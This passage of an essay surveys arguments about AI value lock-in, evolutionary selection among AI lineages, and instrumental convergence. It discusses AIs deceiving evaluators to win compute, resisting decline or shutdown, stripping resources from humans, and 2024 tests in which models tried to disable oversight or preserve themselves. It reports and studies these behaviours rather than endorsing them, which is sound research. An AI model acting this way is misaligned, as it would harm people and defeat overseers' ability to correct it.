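- The institution could frequently reset its systems to an earlier state that it has tested thoroughly.
- Before an important decision, it could restart several copies of the original system, brief each one differently, and have them compare their conclusions.
- Less experienced copies could supervise a system that needs long experience for its work, and block anything catastrophic.
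- If some line of argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could forbid them to pursue it, and in the extreme case it could halt progress in philosophy or technology altogether.

The last of these is a large sacrifice, but it makes the basic claim hard to dismiss. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because a civilisation willing to stagnate needs to learn very little. They are less sure that nothing else could cause drift, and admit they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source.

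Past regimes have collapsed much sooner. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues reply that regimes have fallen because of foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, and rebellion by the people who were supposed to defend them, and that a dominant institution staffed by loyal AIs would face none of these. (Ageing may matter less than one would think. They mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without it.)

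They also give a reason to expect some lock-in eventually. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will enter one sooner or later. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the chance of it happening within 5,000 years is over 99%. But their main claim is about what is feasible, and they don't estimate how likely anyone is to cause lock-in.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, regards value drift as normal. He sees no obvious limit to how far values can move from today's, because the historical trend looks like a random walk, a series of steps in unpredictable directions. He expects drift to speed up because its pace roughly follows that of social change.

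Hanson distinguishes two ways the dominant values of a society can change. People or machines can change their minds, or influence can pass from some of them to others. He accepts that AIs might keep their values in a small, separate part of the system that later changes don't touch. This would mostly stop them from changing their minds, but influence would keep shifting. For example, if one of ten lineages with fixed goals grows from running on a tenth of the world's computers to running on nine tenths, its goal becomes dominant even though no system has changed its goal.

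The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. Finnveden and colleagues find the longest periods of stability when they assume an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which could stop any rival from growing. Hanson considers a world government too difficult and dangerous to attempt for now. If he is right, individual lineages might keep their goals for a very long time while the mix of goals in the world keeps changing.

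### Whether competition would go on shaping values

Some goals seem to make a lineage more competitive than others do. A lineage that spends half its computing power on something it enjoys will grow more slowly than one that reinvests everything. Over time, the lineages that reinvest everything would probably crowd out the others.

But a patient lineage can copy the winning strategy by putting all its resources into growth now and pursuing its other goals later. A lineage that wants to fill the world with happy people would then behave almost identically to one that only wants to grow for a long time, and competition would give neither much advantage. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point when they list conditions under which values might stabilise by default, one of which is that AI systems are equally good at pursuing instrumental goals whatever their final goals are.

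This reply assumes that the patient lineage can pass on its goal without slowing its growth. In practice, it has to test its successors, reject promising designs that it can't verify, and limit the number of copies it releases. A lineage that accepts almost any powerful successor can skip these steps and grow faster. Perfect copying would remove much of this difference, but only for systems that don't need to improve.

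A lineage that takes no care to preserve its goals may spread widely but end up with descendants that have nothing in common with it. So competition probably favours an intermediate amount of care, and less of it when radically new designs offer large gains.

A related claim is that selection favours expansionist values. The weak form is nearly a truism, because a lineage that wants more hardware will tend to get more than one that considers expansion wrong. The strength of the effect is much less certain. If almost every goal gives an agent an instrumental reason to expand, most lineages will expand at similar rates, and only the few that object to growth or are satisfied with a small fixed amount will fall behind.

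### The argument that selection favours selfish AIs

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will tend to make the most influential AIs selfish. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified as sufficient for natural selection in any medium: individuals vary, descendants resemble their predecessors, and some variants leave more descendants than others. AI systems appear to meet all three, because developers build many kinds of system, reuse code and data from earlier versions, and copy whatever succeeds.

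His next premise is that competition will make this selection strong and weaken human control over it. Companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI will beat those that insist on checking everything, so the cautious ones will either give up their caution or lose.

He then argues that selection usually rewards selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, an AI that avoids breaking the law only when it might get caught has all the options of a strictly law-abiding AI, plus a few more. All else being equal, it will sometimes do better and will never need to do worse.

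The last premise is that the usual sources of altruism won't protect humans. Animals help their relatives because relatives share their genes, but humans and AIs aren't relatives in this sense. Animals also help those who may return the favour, and humans might have little to offer far more capable AIs.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding, which has produced many meek, obedient animals. Dogs vary, they inherit their temperaments, and people often kill an aggressive dog or prevent it from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks establishes that selection will occur in the minimal sense, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection, where nobody chooses.

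They add that AI evolution is an untypical case of natural selection in other respects. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so the family tree is full of cross-connections, and engineers can redesign a system from scratch instead of making small random changes. (Borrowing also works against divergence, since two lineages that keep copying from each other will have more in common.)

Domestication in this sense doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AIs for lethality while keeping complete control of their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue only that selfishness isn't the default result.

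Boudry and Friederich argue that companies under competitive pressure can still select for docility, since aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, and the costs of the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has far more uses. They also concede that engineers understand its workings less well, though people bred crops and animals for millennia without knowing anything about DNA.

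The comparison with breeding has a weakness. Breeders could see which dogs bit people, but an AI that understands how humans choose between systems could behave well until the choice is over. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair criticism of Hendrycks's argument, but training can instil an unintended goal without any evolution, and selection could then favour the systems that hide such goals best. Boudry and Friederich set aside scenarios without a gradual build-up of selfishness because these aren't Darwinian, and don't claim to have ruled them out.

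They do agree with Hendrycks that if AIs "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, selection over many generations could produce systems that strive for dominance and resist being switched off. They doubt that superintelligent AIs would submit to such a blind process, since such AIs could plan their own evolution. But each lineage could plan its successors with great foresight while nobody planned the competition between lineages, just as a market can produce results that no firm wanted even though every firm plans.

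Biologists have since joined the dispute. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments without such control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they want human control of AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomes the distinction but thinks the dangerous scenario is further off than they suggest.

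By July 2026 the two sides were mainly arguing about timing. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) notes that Boudry also regards uncontrolled evolution as a serious threat, and argues that uncertainty is no reason to postpone precautions. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators have no measurable way to tell when a breeder scenario has turned into an ecosystem. That criticism seems right, and it matters because the change could be gradual, with AIs taking over the design of their successors while humans still control the hardware.

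### A model of self-designing AIs

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this intermediate case. AIs design their successors, and humans decide how much computing power each design gets.

The model starts with one program, which designs successors, which design successors of their own. The possible designs form a tree that branches forever and never returns to an earlier point. In biology, by contrast, mutations are small and one mutation can roughly reverse another. Harris writes *Q*<sub>*nm*</sub> for the probability that program *m* designs program *n*, and *f*<sub>*m*</sub> for the fitness of *m*, which is the amount of computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants. If *y* is the quantity of a program in a given generation and *m* is the parent of *n*, then

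*y*<sub>*n*</sub>(*t* + 1) = *Q*<sub>*nm*</sub> × *f*<sub>*m*</sub> × *y*<sub>*m*</sub>(*t*).

Suppose one unit of program A has a fitness of 2 and is equally likely to design B or C. The next generation contains one unit of each. If B has a fitness of 3 and C has a fitness of 1, the generation after that contains three units descended from B and one from C, so B's branch makes up 75% of the population.

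Fitness does not have to rise in this set-up. If each program designs only one successor, there are no alternatives to select among, and if each successor is also a little worse than the last, the population gets worse forever.

High fitness today is also no guarantee of success later, because a program can win plenty of resources and then design useless successors. Harris therefore defines a lineage exponent. If one unit of program *n* has *Z*<sub>*n*</sub>(*s*) units of descendants after *s* generations, its exponent is

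*g*<sub>*n*</sub> = lim<sub>*s*→∞</sub> *Z*<sub>*n*</sub>(*s*)<sup>1/*s*</sup>,

the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. This average is a geometric mean, which punishes bad generations heavily. A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of √(1 × 4) = 2, so it loses to a lineage with a steady 2.2, even though the ordinary average of 1 and 4 is 2.5. (If growth keeps fluctuating over longer and longer periods, the limit may not exist, and Harris then works with upper and lower bounds.)

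Under the takeover criterion, if one part of the population has a higher exponent than all the rest, its share approaches 100%. Even an advantage that would hardly show in a single generation can lead to an almost complete takeover. If two lineages start at equal size, and one grows by a factor of 1.05 every generation while the other stays the same size, the first makes up 92% of the population after 50 generations. After 100 generations, it has grown by a factor of 1.05<sup>100</sup> ≈ 131.5, so its share is 131.5 / 132.5, or about 99%.

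The criterion concerns lineages, and a lineage can spread without its founder's goal. Suppose a careful lineage grows by 1.05 per generation and always preserves its goal. A careless lineage saves the cost of testing and grows by 1.06, but 1% of its goal-bearing systems lose the original goal at each handover and never regain it. If the two start equal, then after 100 generations:

| Part of the population | Share |
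| --- | --- |
| Careful lineage | 28% |
| Careless lineage, original goal | 26% |
| Careless lineage, other goals | 46% |

The careless lineage has won in Harris's sense, with 72% of the population, but its founder's goal is slightly less common than the goal of the careful lineage's founder. Nearly half the population pursues goals that neither founder had. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why it matters both how fast a lineage spreads and how reliably it passes on its goals.

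### Locking and deception

Harris then gives a condition called *η*-locking (*η* is the Greek letter eta) that would make fitness rise reliably. It requires every program to have at least some fixed probability *η* of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies.

Suppose the first program has a fitness of 2, locks 5% of its offspring, and otherwise designs successors whose fitness never exceeds 1.5. The first generation then contains 0.1 units of locked copies and 1.9 units of other offspring. The locked copies double each generation while the rest grow by at most half, so the locked copies are in the majority by the twelfth generation. Locking therefore keeps a good design from disappearing just because its successors are bad.

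Harris proves that with locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that any reachable program attains or approaches, and the share of locked programs approaches 100%. If a program's goal is part of its code, its locked copies keep that goal, so selection would produce something like lock-in without anyone planning it.

This assumes that a program's fitness never changes, which is unlikely to hold for long in the real world. In the model, a locked copy is as good after a thousand generations as it was at first. Real customers and developers stop paying for an old system when a better one appears or when the work changes. If fitness has no upper limit, even Harris's mathematical result fails, and useless programs can continue to make up a large part of the population.

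Convergence is also only as good as the measure of fitness. Harris considers a case in which humans allocate resources by their own judgement, so that a program can gain by being useful or by deceiving its evaluators. Total fitness is the sum of the two contributions:

*f* = *f*<sub>C</sub> + *f*<sub>D</sub>,

where *f*<sub>C</sub> comes from capability and *f*<sub>D</sub> from deception. Programs inherit the two traits independently. With locking and bounded fitness, both contributions converge to their maximum, because a population that is highly capable but honest still has a lower total than one that is equally capable and deceptive. If capability gives a growth factor of 1.05 and deception adds 0.02, a deceptive lineage that starts level with an honest one has about 87% of the population after 100 generations.

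Harris suggests allocating resources by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. Programs might still learn to exploit flaws in the task, but they would gain nothing by fooling a person. However, much of what people want from an AI, including honesty, is hard to turn into such a task. The result also assumes that deception gives programs an advantage. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to look for deceitful systems and remove them. If developers caught enough of them, *f*<sub>D</sub> would be negative and selection would favour honesty.

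Harris notes that if one badly misaligned program is enough to cause a catastrophe, a population could be dangerous even when almost all of its programs are well behaved.

### Spreading without fighting

The AIs in Harris's model don't interact. Each program's fitness is fixed regardless of what other programs do, so no lineage can attack, threaten, help or trade with another. The model also leaves out communication, strategy and coalitions. Programs can't adapt to what humans or other AIs do, and lineages can't merge or borrow each other's code.

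In this model, one lineage therefore takes over without attacking the other. Suppose the lineages with exponents 1.05 and 1.00 start with 500 processors each. After 100 generations, the slower lineage has about 8 left, though the faster one hasn't harmed it or even noticed it. Humans kept giving more processors to the systems that did better, much as people who switched to a new web browser put older ones out of use.

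Selection would favour hostility if harming rivals made a lineage grow faster on balance, but it could equally favour cooperation if lineages grew faster by helping each other. Harris mentions evolutionary game theory, which studies such cases, as a way to extend the model. The people who control the processors could also select against hostility by denying processors to any lineage that sabotaged another.

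The slower lineage might resist its decline. If it could foresee having only 8 processors left, it would have an instrumental reason to resist while it still had 500, whatever its final goal.

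## Why different goals can lead to competition for the same resources

Processors are useful to a system whether its goal is to produce proofs, proteins or digits of pi, and energy, money and raw materials are about as widely useful. Systems whose final goals have nothing in common could therefore compete for the same resources, including those that people already use.

### The thesis and its two claims

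Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk on his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argues that unless its designers are very careful, a capable enough robot will break into other machines, copy itself onto them and steal resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Space, time, energy and matter help with almost every goal, and a goal about chess gives no weight to whoever already has them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives a milder version, in which the robot wants computing power for its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors.

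Bostrom dislikes the word "drives" because it suggests an urge that the system feels and might resist. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but we don't describe this as a drive to file. Similarly, a system could collect processors because they are useful for its other goals, without feeling an urge to collect them.

Nick Bostrom gives the standard statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many final goals and situations, so they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His list includes resources, survival, goal preservation, better reasoning and better technology.

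The instrumental convergence thesis holds that resources would help with most goals, and that agents will therefore pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that the second claim doesn't always follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway.

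A resource can also be easy to get and still not worth taking. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Whether an agent pursues a resource depends on how hard it is to get and on what else the agent cares about.

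Thorstad mainly asks whether AI systems would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that they would seek some power. Most people, for example, want a salary, but very few want to rule the world. The weaker claim is enough for competition between AI systems, since two systems can be rivals for a few more processors even if neither aims to take over.

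### Harm through indifference

Suppose an agent can take ten units of energy from an inhabited region, and moving them uses up one unit. If the agent values each unit it ends up with at 1 and gives no weight to the inhabitants, it gains 10 − 1 = 9, so it takes the energy.

Now suppose it counts the inhabitants' loss as a cost *L*. It takes the energy whenever

10 − 1 − *L* > 0,

so it has a reason to leave the energy alone only if *L* is more than 9. An agent that values each unit the inhabitants lose at half of one of its own has *L* = 5. It still takes everything, for a net gain of 4. A moderate concern for others doesn't protect them if the gain is large. (A high enough price would protect them without any concern at all. If moving the ten units used up eleven, even an indifferent agent would leave them where they are.)

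Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove a general version of this. Their universe consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. What it can do depends on the resources it has, and its actions can use resources up or produce more. The agent values the final state *s* of the universe at the sum of its values for the regions,

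*U*(*s*) = *U*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + *U*<sub>2</sub>(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *U*<sub>*n*</sub>(*s*<sub>*n*</sub>),

and follows whichever feasible plan makes this sum highest. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same value for it.

The paper uses the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that returns whatever resources it borrows and yields something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to build but return more than that. If such a plan exists in a region the agent is indifferent to, and the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, then every optimal plan extracts resources from that region. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is greater than the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility. In the example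 with ten units, the improvement is 9.

An agent can care about a region without caring about the people in it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can get one unit of energy by burning a bit, which permanently turns the bit into an X, and it can spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

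Suppose people live in a region that reads 0110, next to an empty region that reads 0000. If the agent cares only about the empty region and leaves the people alone, the most it can get is two 1s, by burning two of the empty region's zeros to flip the other two. It can get four by burning the whole inhabited region instead, so it does. Now suppose it values 1s equally in both regions. The most it can get is then five 1s in total, and every way of getting there changes both zeros in the people's region. Even though the agent now cares about their region, this doesn't help the people if they liked it as it was.

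Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute to Tipler the objection that resources are so abundant that powerful systems will leave humanity alone. They reply that an agent with access to the asteroid belt can use the Earth as well. It would leave the Earth alone only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded. The yield is considerable, since a square metre of land gets about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it stores about 100 million joules on average. In the example with ten units, finding a thousand units elsewhere doesn't reduce the gain of 9, as long as the agent still has a use for more energy.

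An indifferent agent would have the same reason to strip resources from a data centre where another AI system runs as from a region where humans live.

The model's weakness is that it assumes an agent that maximises perfectly, foresees the effects of its actions and stands outside the world it acts on. The agent also has no real rivals, because other agents appear only as part of how a region responds. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems don't show when a limited system would start to behave this way. They agree with critics that such an agent would trade with others, but only while it gains more from trade than from force.

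### Counting goals

Most AI developers don't intend to build an agent that is indifferent to others around it, so the formal debate since 2016 has been about what an agent with an unknown goal would probably do.

Thorstad gives a detailed account of the best-known attempt to answer this, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward in each. A reward one step later counts for *γ* times as much as a reward now, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state *s* as

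Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the best plan earns from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1. A state has high power if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

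Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power under "most" reward functions, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. To illustrate "most", suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or go through a door and settle in one of three rooms, and it cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to distribute the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 among these four endings. Being switched off earns the 4 in six of them and one of the rooms earns it in the other 18, so the robot does best by staying on under three quarters of these goals.

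The step from keeping options open to accumulating resources is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues suggested that when *γ* is close to 1, optimal behaviour will tend to involve accumulating resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad notes that they did not argue for this at length.

He also objects to counting goals in this way. Suppose the off switch leads to a place he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and there are three ordinary states outside it, the best of the thirteen is in Dreamland under 10/13, or 77%, of the ways to distribute the rewards. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, developers can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. One could reply that any sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same. But then the number of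 states an option leads to isn't a good guide to whether an agent will choose it, which also weakens the argument about the off switch.

Thorstad's other main objection is that counting possible goals doesn't show which ones an agent is likely to acquire. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the two numbers, he would be a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of swaps that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

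Turner and colleagues' result can predict behaviour only if the reshuffled goals are about as likely as the original. Training doesn't produce goals by shuffling, as the fairly predictable preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents show. But some of those preferences were unintended, so a goal can be far from random and still not be what the developer wanted.

### How large the bias is

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, gets her desires at random. He scores each way the world could turn out by how well it would satisfy her. He assumes that these scores all have the same expected value, that each is as likely to be above that value by any given amount as below it by the same amount, and that they are independent, so knowing how much Sia likes some worlds doesn't help predict how much she likes the others.

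Under these assumptions, in a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is to seize everyone's land and the other is to water the garden. With three or more acts, and with values that follow a normal distribution, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one example with three acts, her probabilities of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance.

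He finds stronger effects when one choice leads to another. Suppose Sia can take one prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose from four others tomorrow. If each of the five is equally likely to be her favourite, she takes today's prize only 20% of the time. Random desires therefore favour acts that allow more choices later, and they often favour goal preservation too.

An AI that wants more choices doesn't necessarily want to survive or own things. Gallow imagines a game in which an AI called Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Her bias toward later choices makes her more likely to play roulette. It is also unclear that getting rid of humans would give her more choices, since other agents tend to create decisions for her to make.

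Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that he deals mostly with one-off decisions, whereas dangerous behaviour would probably involve a sequence of them. They think his brief treatment of sequences doesn't contradict the thesis. This seems right for the prize game, where the bias is large, but not for resources, where he found no bias in either setting.

The assumption of independence probably matters more. A system that wants to compute digits of pi prefers any world with two billion digits to any world with one billion, whatever else is in them. The values it assigns to different worlds are therefore closely related, and more processors help it reach the worlds it prefers. Sia's random desires have no such pattern. She might love one world with a billion digits and hate another that differs from it by a single digit, so processors are of no general use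 to her. Gallow's result is a good reply to anyone who infers that an AI will want resources because it could want anything, but it is less relevant to systems that people train to produce more of something.

### When power predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a position between the two camps. He assumes the agent maximises expected utility and makes three assumptions about its unknown goal: no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values, no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can bring about.

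Suppose three projects are competing and only one can succeed. With its present hardware, an agent can give any one project a 50% chance and leave the others with 25% each. With more hardware, it could give its favourite an 80% chance and leave the others with 10% each. The extra hardware widens the agent's range of options whichever project it favours, and Tarsney proves that in such cases an agent with a random goal is almost certain to prefer the wider range.

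The agent would even risk a disaster to get the hardware. If it values its favourite project's success at 1 and the others' at 0, not trying for the hardware has an expected value of 0.5. Trying, with a probability *p* of a disaster worth 0, has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × 0.8, which is higher than 0.5 as long as *p* is below 37.5%.

Few real choices are this simple, because most acts open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. His proof compares two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, suppose an agent can either rule out one of them, which leaves the other three equally likely, or boost one to a probability of 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. The better choice depends on the agent:

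| Type of agent | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it boosts one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, three are worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. Predicting which option an agent will probably take requires knowing which type is more common.

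The uncertainty mostly disappears if one option is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts a good deal about systems that have a real chance of such power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or pursuing it would mean giving up a great deal. It may predict little about systems in a world like today's, where even the strongest party can't hope for nearly absolute power and seeking more power is risky.

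A world with several AI lineages of similar strength would be more like the second case. Bostrom's most dramatic examples involve a superintelligence without serious rivals, and he accepts that an agent competing with others of similar power may find expansion not worthwhile. A latecomer may find that others have already secured everything within reach. Rivals therefore make it harder to predict that any one system will try to seize everything, but they don't increase the supply of processors.

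People can sometimes gain power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. But if they wanted different toppings and wouldn't give way, one could be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others couldn't prevent it. He thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous in such cases, and leaves the exact conditions to future work.

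### Unlimited and satiable goals

The amount of resources a system seeks depends on what its goal is about and on whether a limited amount is enough to achieve it. The protein system and the proof system conflict because each can always use more processors, so they would still conflict if they had more than 100 to share. If the protein system could use at most 40 and the proof system at most 50, ten would be left over and they would not conflict. A goal is satiable if some finite amount of resources is enough for it, and satiable goals conflict only when the amounts they require add up to more than is available.

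A system may keep using resources even if its goal sounds like one it could fully satisfy. Bostrom considers a system whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but if checking has no downside and the system has no better use for its resources, it will never stop.

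Even a small risk can stop a system with a limited goal from taking more resources. Suppose a system has made the paperclips it was asked for, but there is a 1% chance that it has made a mistake, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining chance of error. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If taking the hardware for each check carries a 0.05% risk that the hardware's owner will retaliate by destroying the paperclips, the system does two checks and stops. With an unlimited goal, the next gain might be as large as the last, so the same risk wouldn't deter the system. Limited goals are therefore much safer when other parties can defend what they have.

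Limited goals are less safe when resources take almost no effort to acquire. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet but can build self-replicating spacecraft. A single successful probe could start the colonisation of a large part of the universe. The system could use the extra resources to defend its planet and work out better ways of running it. These gains might be small, but getting them would also take little effort.

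Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish open-ended goals, such as "maximize pleasure", from closed-ended ones, such as "have fun tonight". They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. They also discuss Sharadin's objection that extreme amounts of power generally don't serve a goal better than moderate amounts do, and that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits. They reply that the drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that extreme amounts of power are better than moderate ones for an open-ended goal.

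A specialised method might be more effective than a general search for power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a system able to do many things at once can do both, just as people who know that drinking water is vital also look after their health in other ways. This is plausible for a system with capacity to spare, but one that has to choose between the two would do better to use the specialised method.

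### Near and distant goals

Gathering resources takes time, so it suits longer-term goals. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to collect resources on the way would only delay the milk.

For a longer task, whether a system has reason to take more resources depends on the deadline. Suppose a system computes 10 million digits of pi a day. It could instead stop computing for five days to take over another cluster, then produce 30 million digits a day. Either plan would yield 75 million digits after seven and a half days. The system therefore has a strong reason to take the cluster if its deadline is a month away, but none if it is a week away.

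Impatience has a similar effect even without a deadline. If a digit tomorrow is worth *γ* times as much as a digit today, taking the cluster delays all the output by five days but triples it, which is worthwhile only if 3*γ*<sup>5</sup> > 1, or *γ* is above about 0.80. This example suggests why Turner and colleagues restricted their conjecture about resources to agents with a *γ* close to 1.

Impatience doesn't stop an AI system from expanding once expansion has become worthwhile. Bostrom points out that an agent that gives little weight to what it will gain in the distant future also gives little weight to what it will have to give up then. If sending out another probe is worthwhile now, the same trade can still be worthwhile in a million years. A short deadline is a more reliable safeguard, because a system has no use for resources that arrive after its deadline.

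### Many aims and values learned from people

Most of these models give the agent one utility function, which can include many aims as long as the agent can weigh them against each other. Having many aims doesn't by itself reduce an agent's demand for resources. A system that aims to prove theorems, study proteins and compute digits of pi could use each processor for any of the three. An aim that counts against taking resources, such as Thorstad's example of respect for the law, would restrain the system, but only if that aim outweighs the gain from taking them.

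*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that language models acquire such aims from their training text. Bostrom's argument relies on his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Heylighen denies that this applies to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge and use those values to judge what is relevant. He also thinks they have no urge of their own to survive, dominate or compete for resources. Living things evolved such urges because they die if they fail to maintain themselves, whereas a language model produces text for people and gets its goals from their prompts.

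Heylighen also argues against single-goal optimisers of any kind, on the grounds that no real system could maximise a realistic utility function. Someone buying a household product may care about its price, safety, reliability, looks and effect on the environment, and the list could go on indefinitely. Even with only 24 such criteria, it is impossible to score every option and weigh the criteria precisely. In the open world, there are too many possible combinations for any computer to evaluate. He concludes that this limit rules out the convergence of instrumental values.

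On one view, which follows the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, pursuing a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. If AI systems work like this, many of their goals could be fully met, just as a room that is warm enough needs no more heat.

But a system doesn't need to maximise anything perfectly to work out that more processors would help. Chess programs beat every human player even though they can't calculate every possible game. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a similar objection, that future systems may run on competing habits from training instead of pursuing one coherent goal. They reply that such a system could probably still plan, and that its habits can include seizing useful things, because training selects habits for their usefulness.

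The claim about human values has better support. Thorstad borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, the model refused and said its goal would be to save lives without causing needless harm. A single-minded optimiser might say the same to avoid suspicion, and models' stated preferences are a poor guide to what they will work for. Still, the answer shows that a language model can interpret an instruction in light of other values, which Russell's imaginary system couldn't do.

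Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also cite tests from 2024 in which language models tried to disable oversight or preserve themselves, though they caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. These cases are evidence against the view that such systems never act on instrumental reasons.

Human values don't rule out competition either. Language models learn from the writing of people who hold different values and have often fought over land and water. Even a model that has no goal of acquiring processors will look for them when its user's task requires them, and another system's user may need the same ones.

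## When rivals settle and when they fight

Two systems that need the same processors can divide them peacefully, or each can try to take them all. A fight destroys hardware, wipes out work in progress and ties up computing power in attack and defence. Because this leaves less to divide, some peaceful division should leave both better off than fighting would. Human wars destroy value in the same way and still happen, and political scientists have tried for decades to explain why.

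### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, models war as a lottery that costs both sides something to enter. Sides A and B want the same prize, worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p* and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*. The war costs them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> whoever wins, so it is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. A peaceful division that gives A the share *x* is better than war for both sides whenever

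*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < *x* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

These divisions make up the bargaining range. If the odds are even and fighting takes 0.1 from each side whoever wins, war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each, so any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting. If A would win 80% of the time, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. A gets better terms because it is stronger, but the range is as wide as before, so A's superiority doesn't explain why they would fight.

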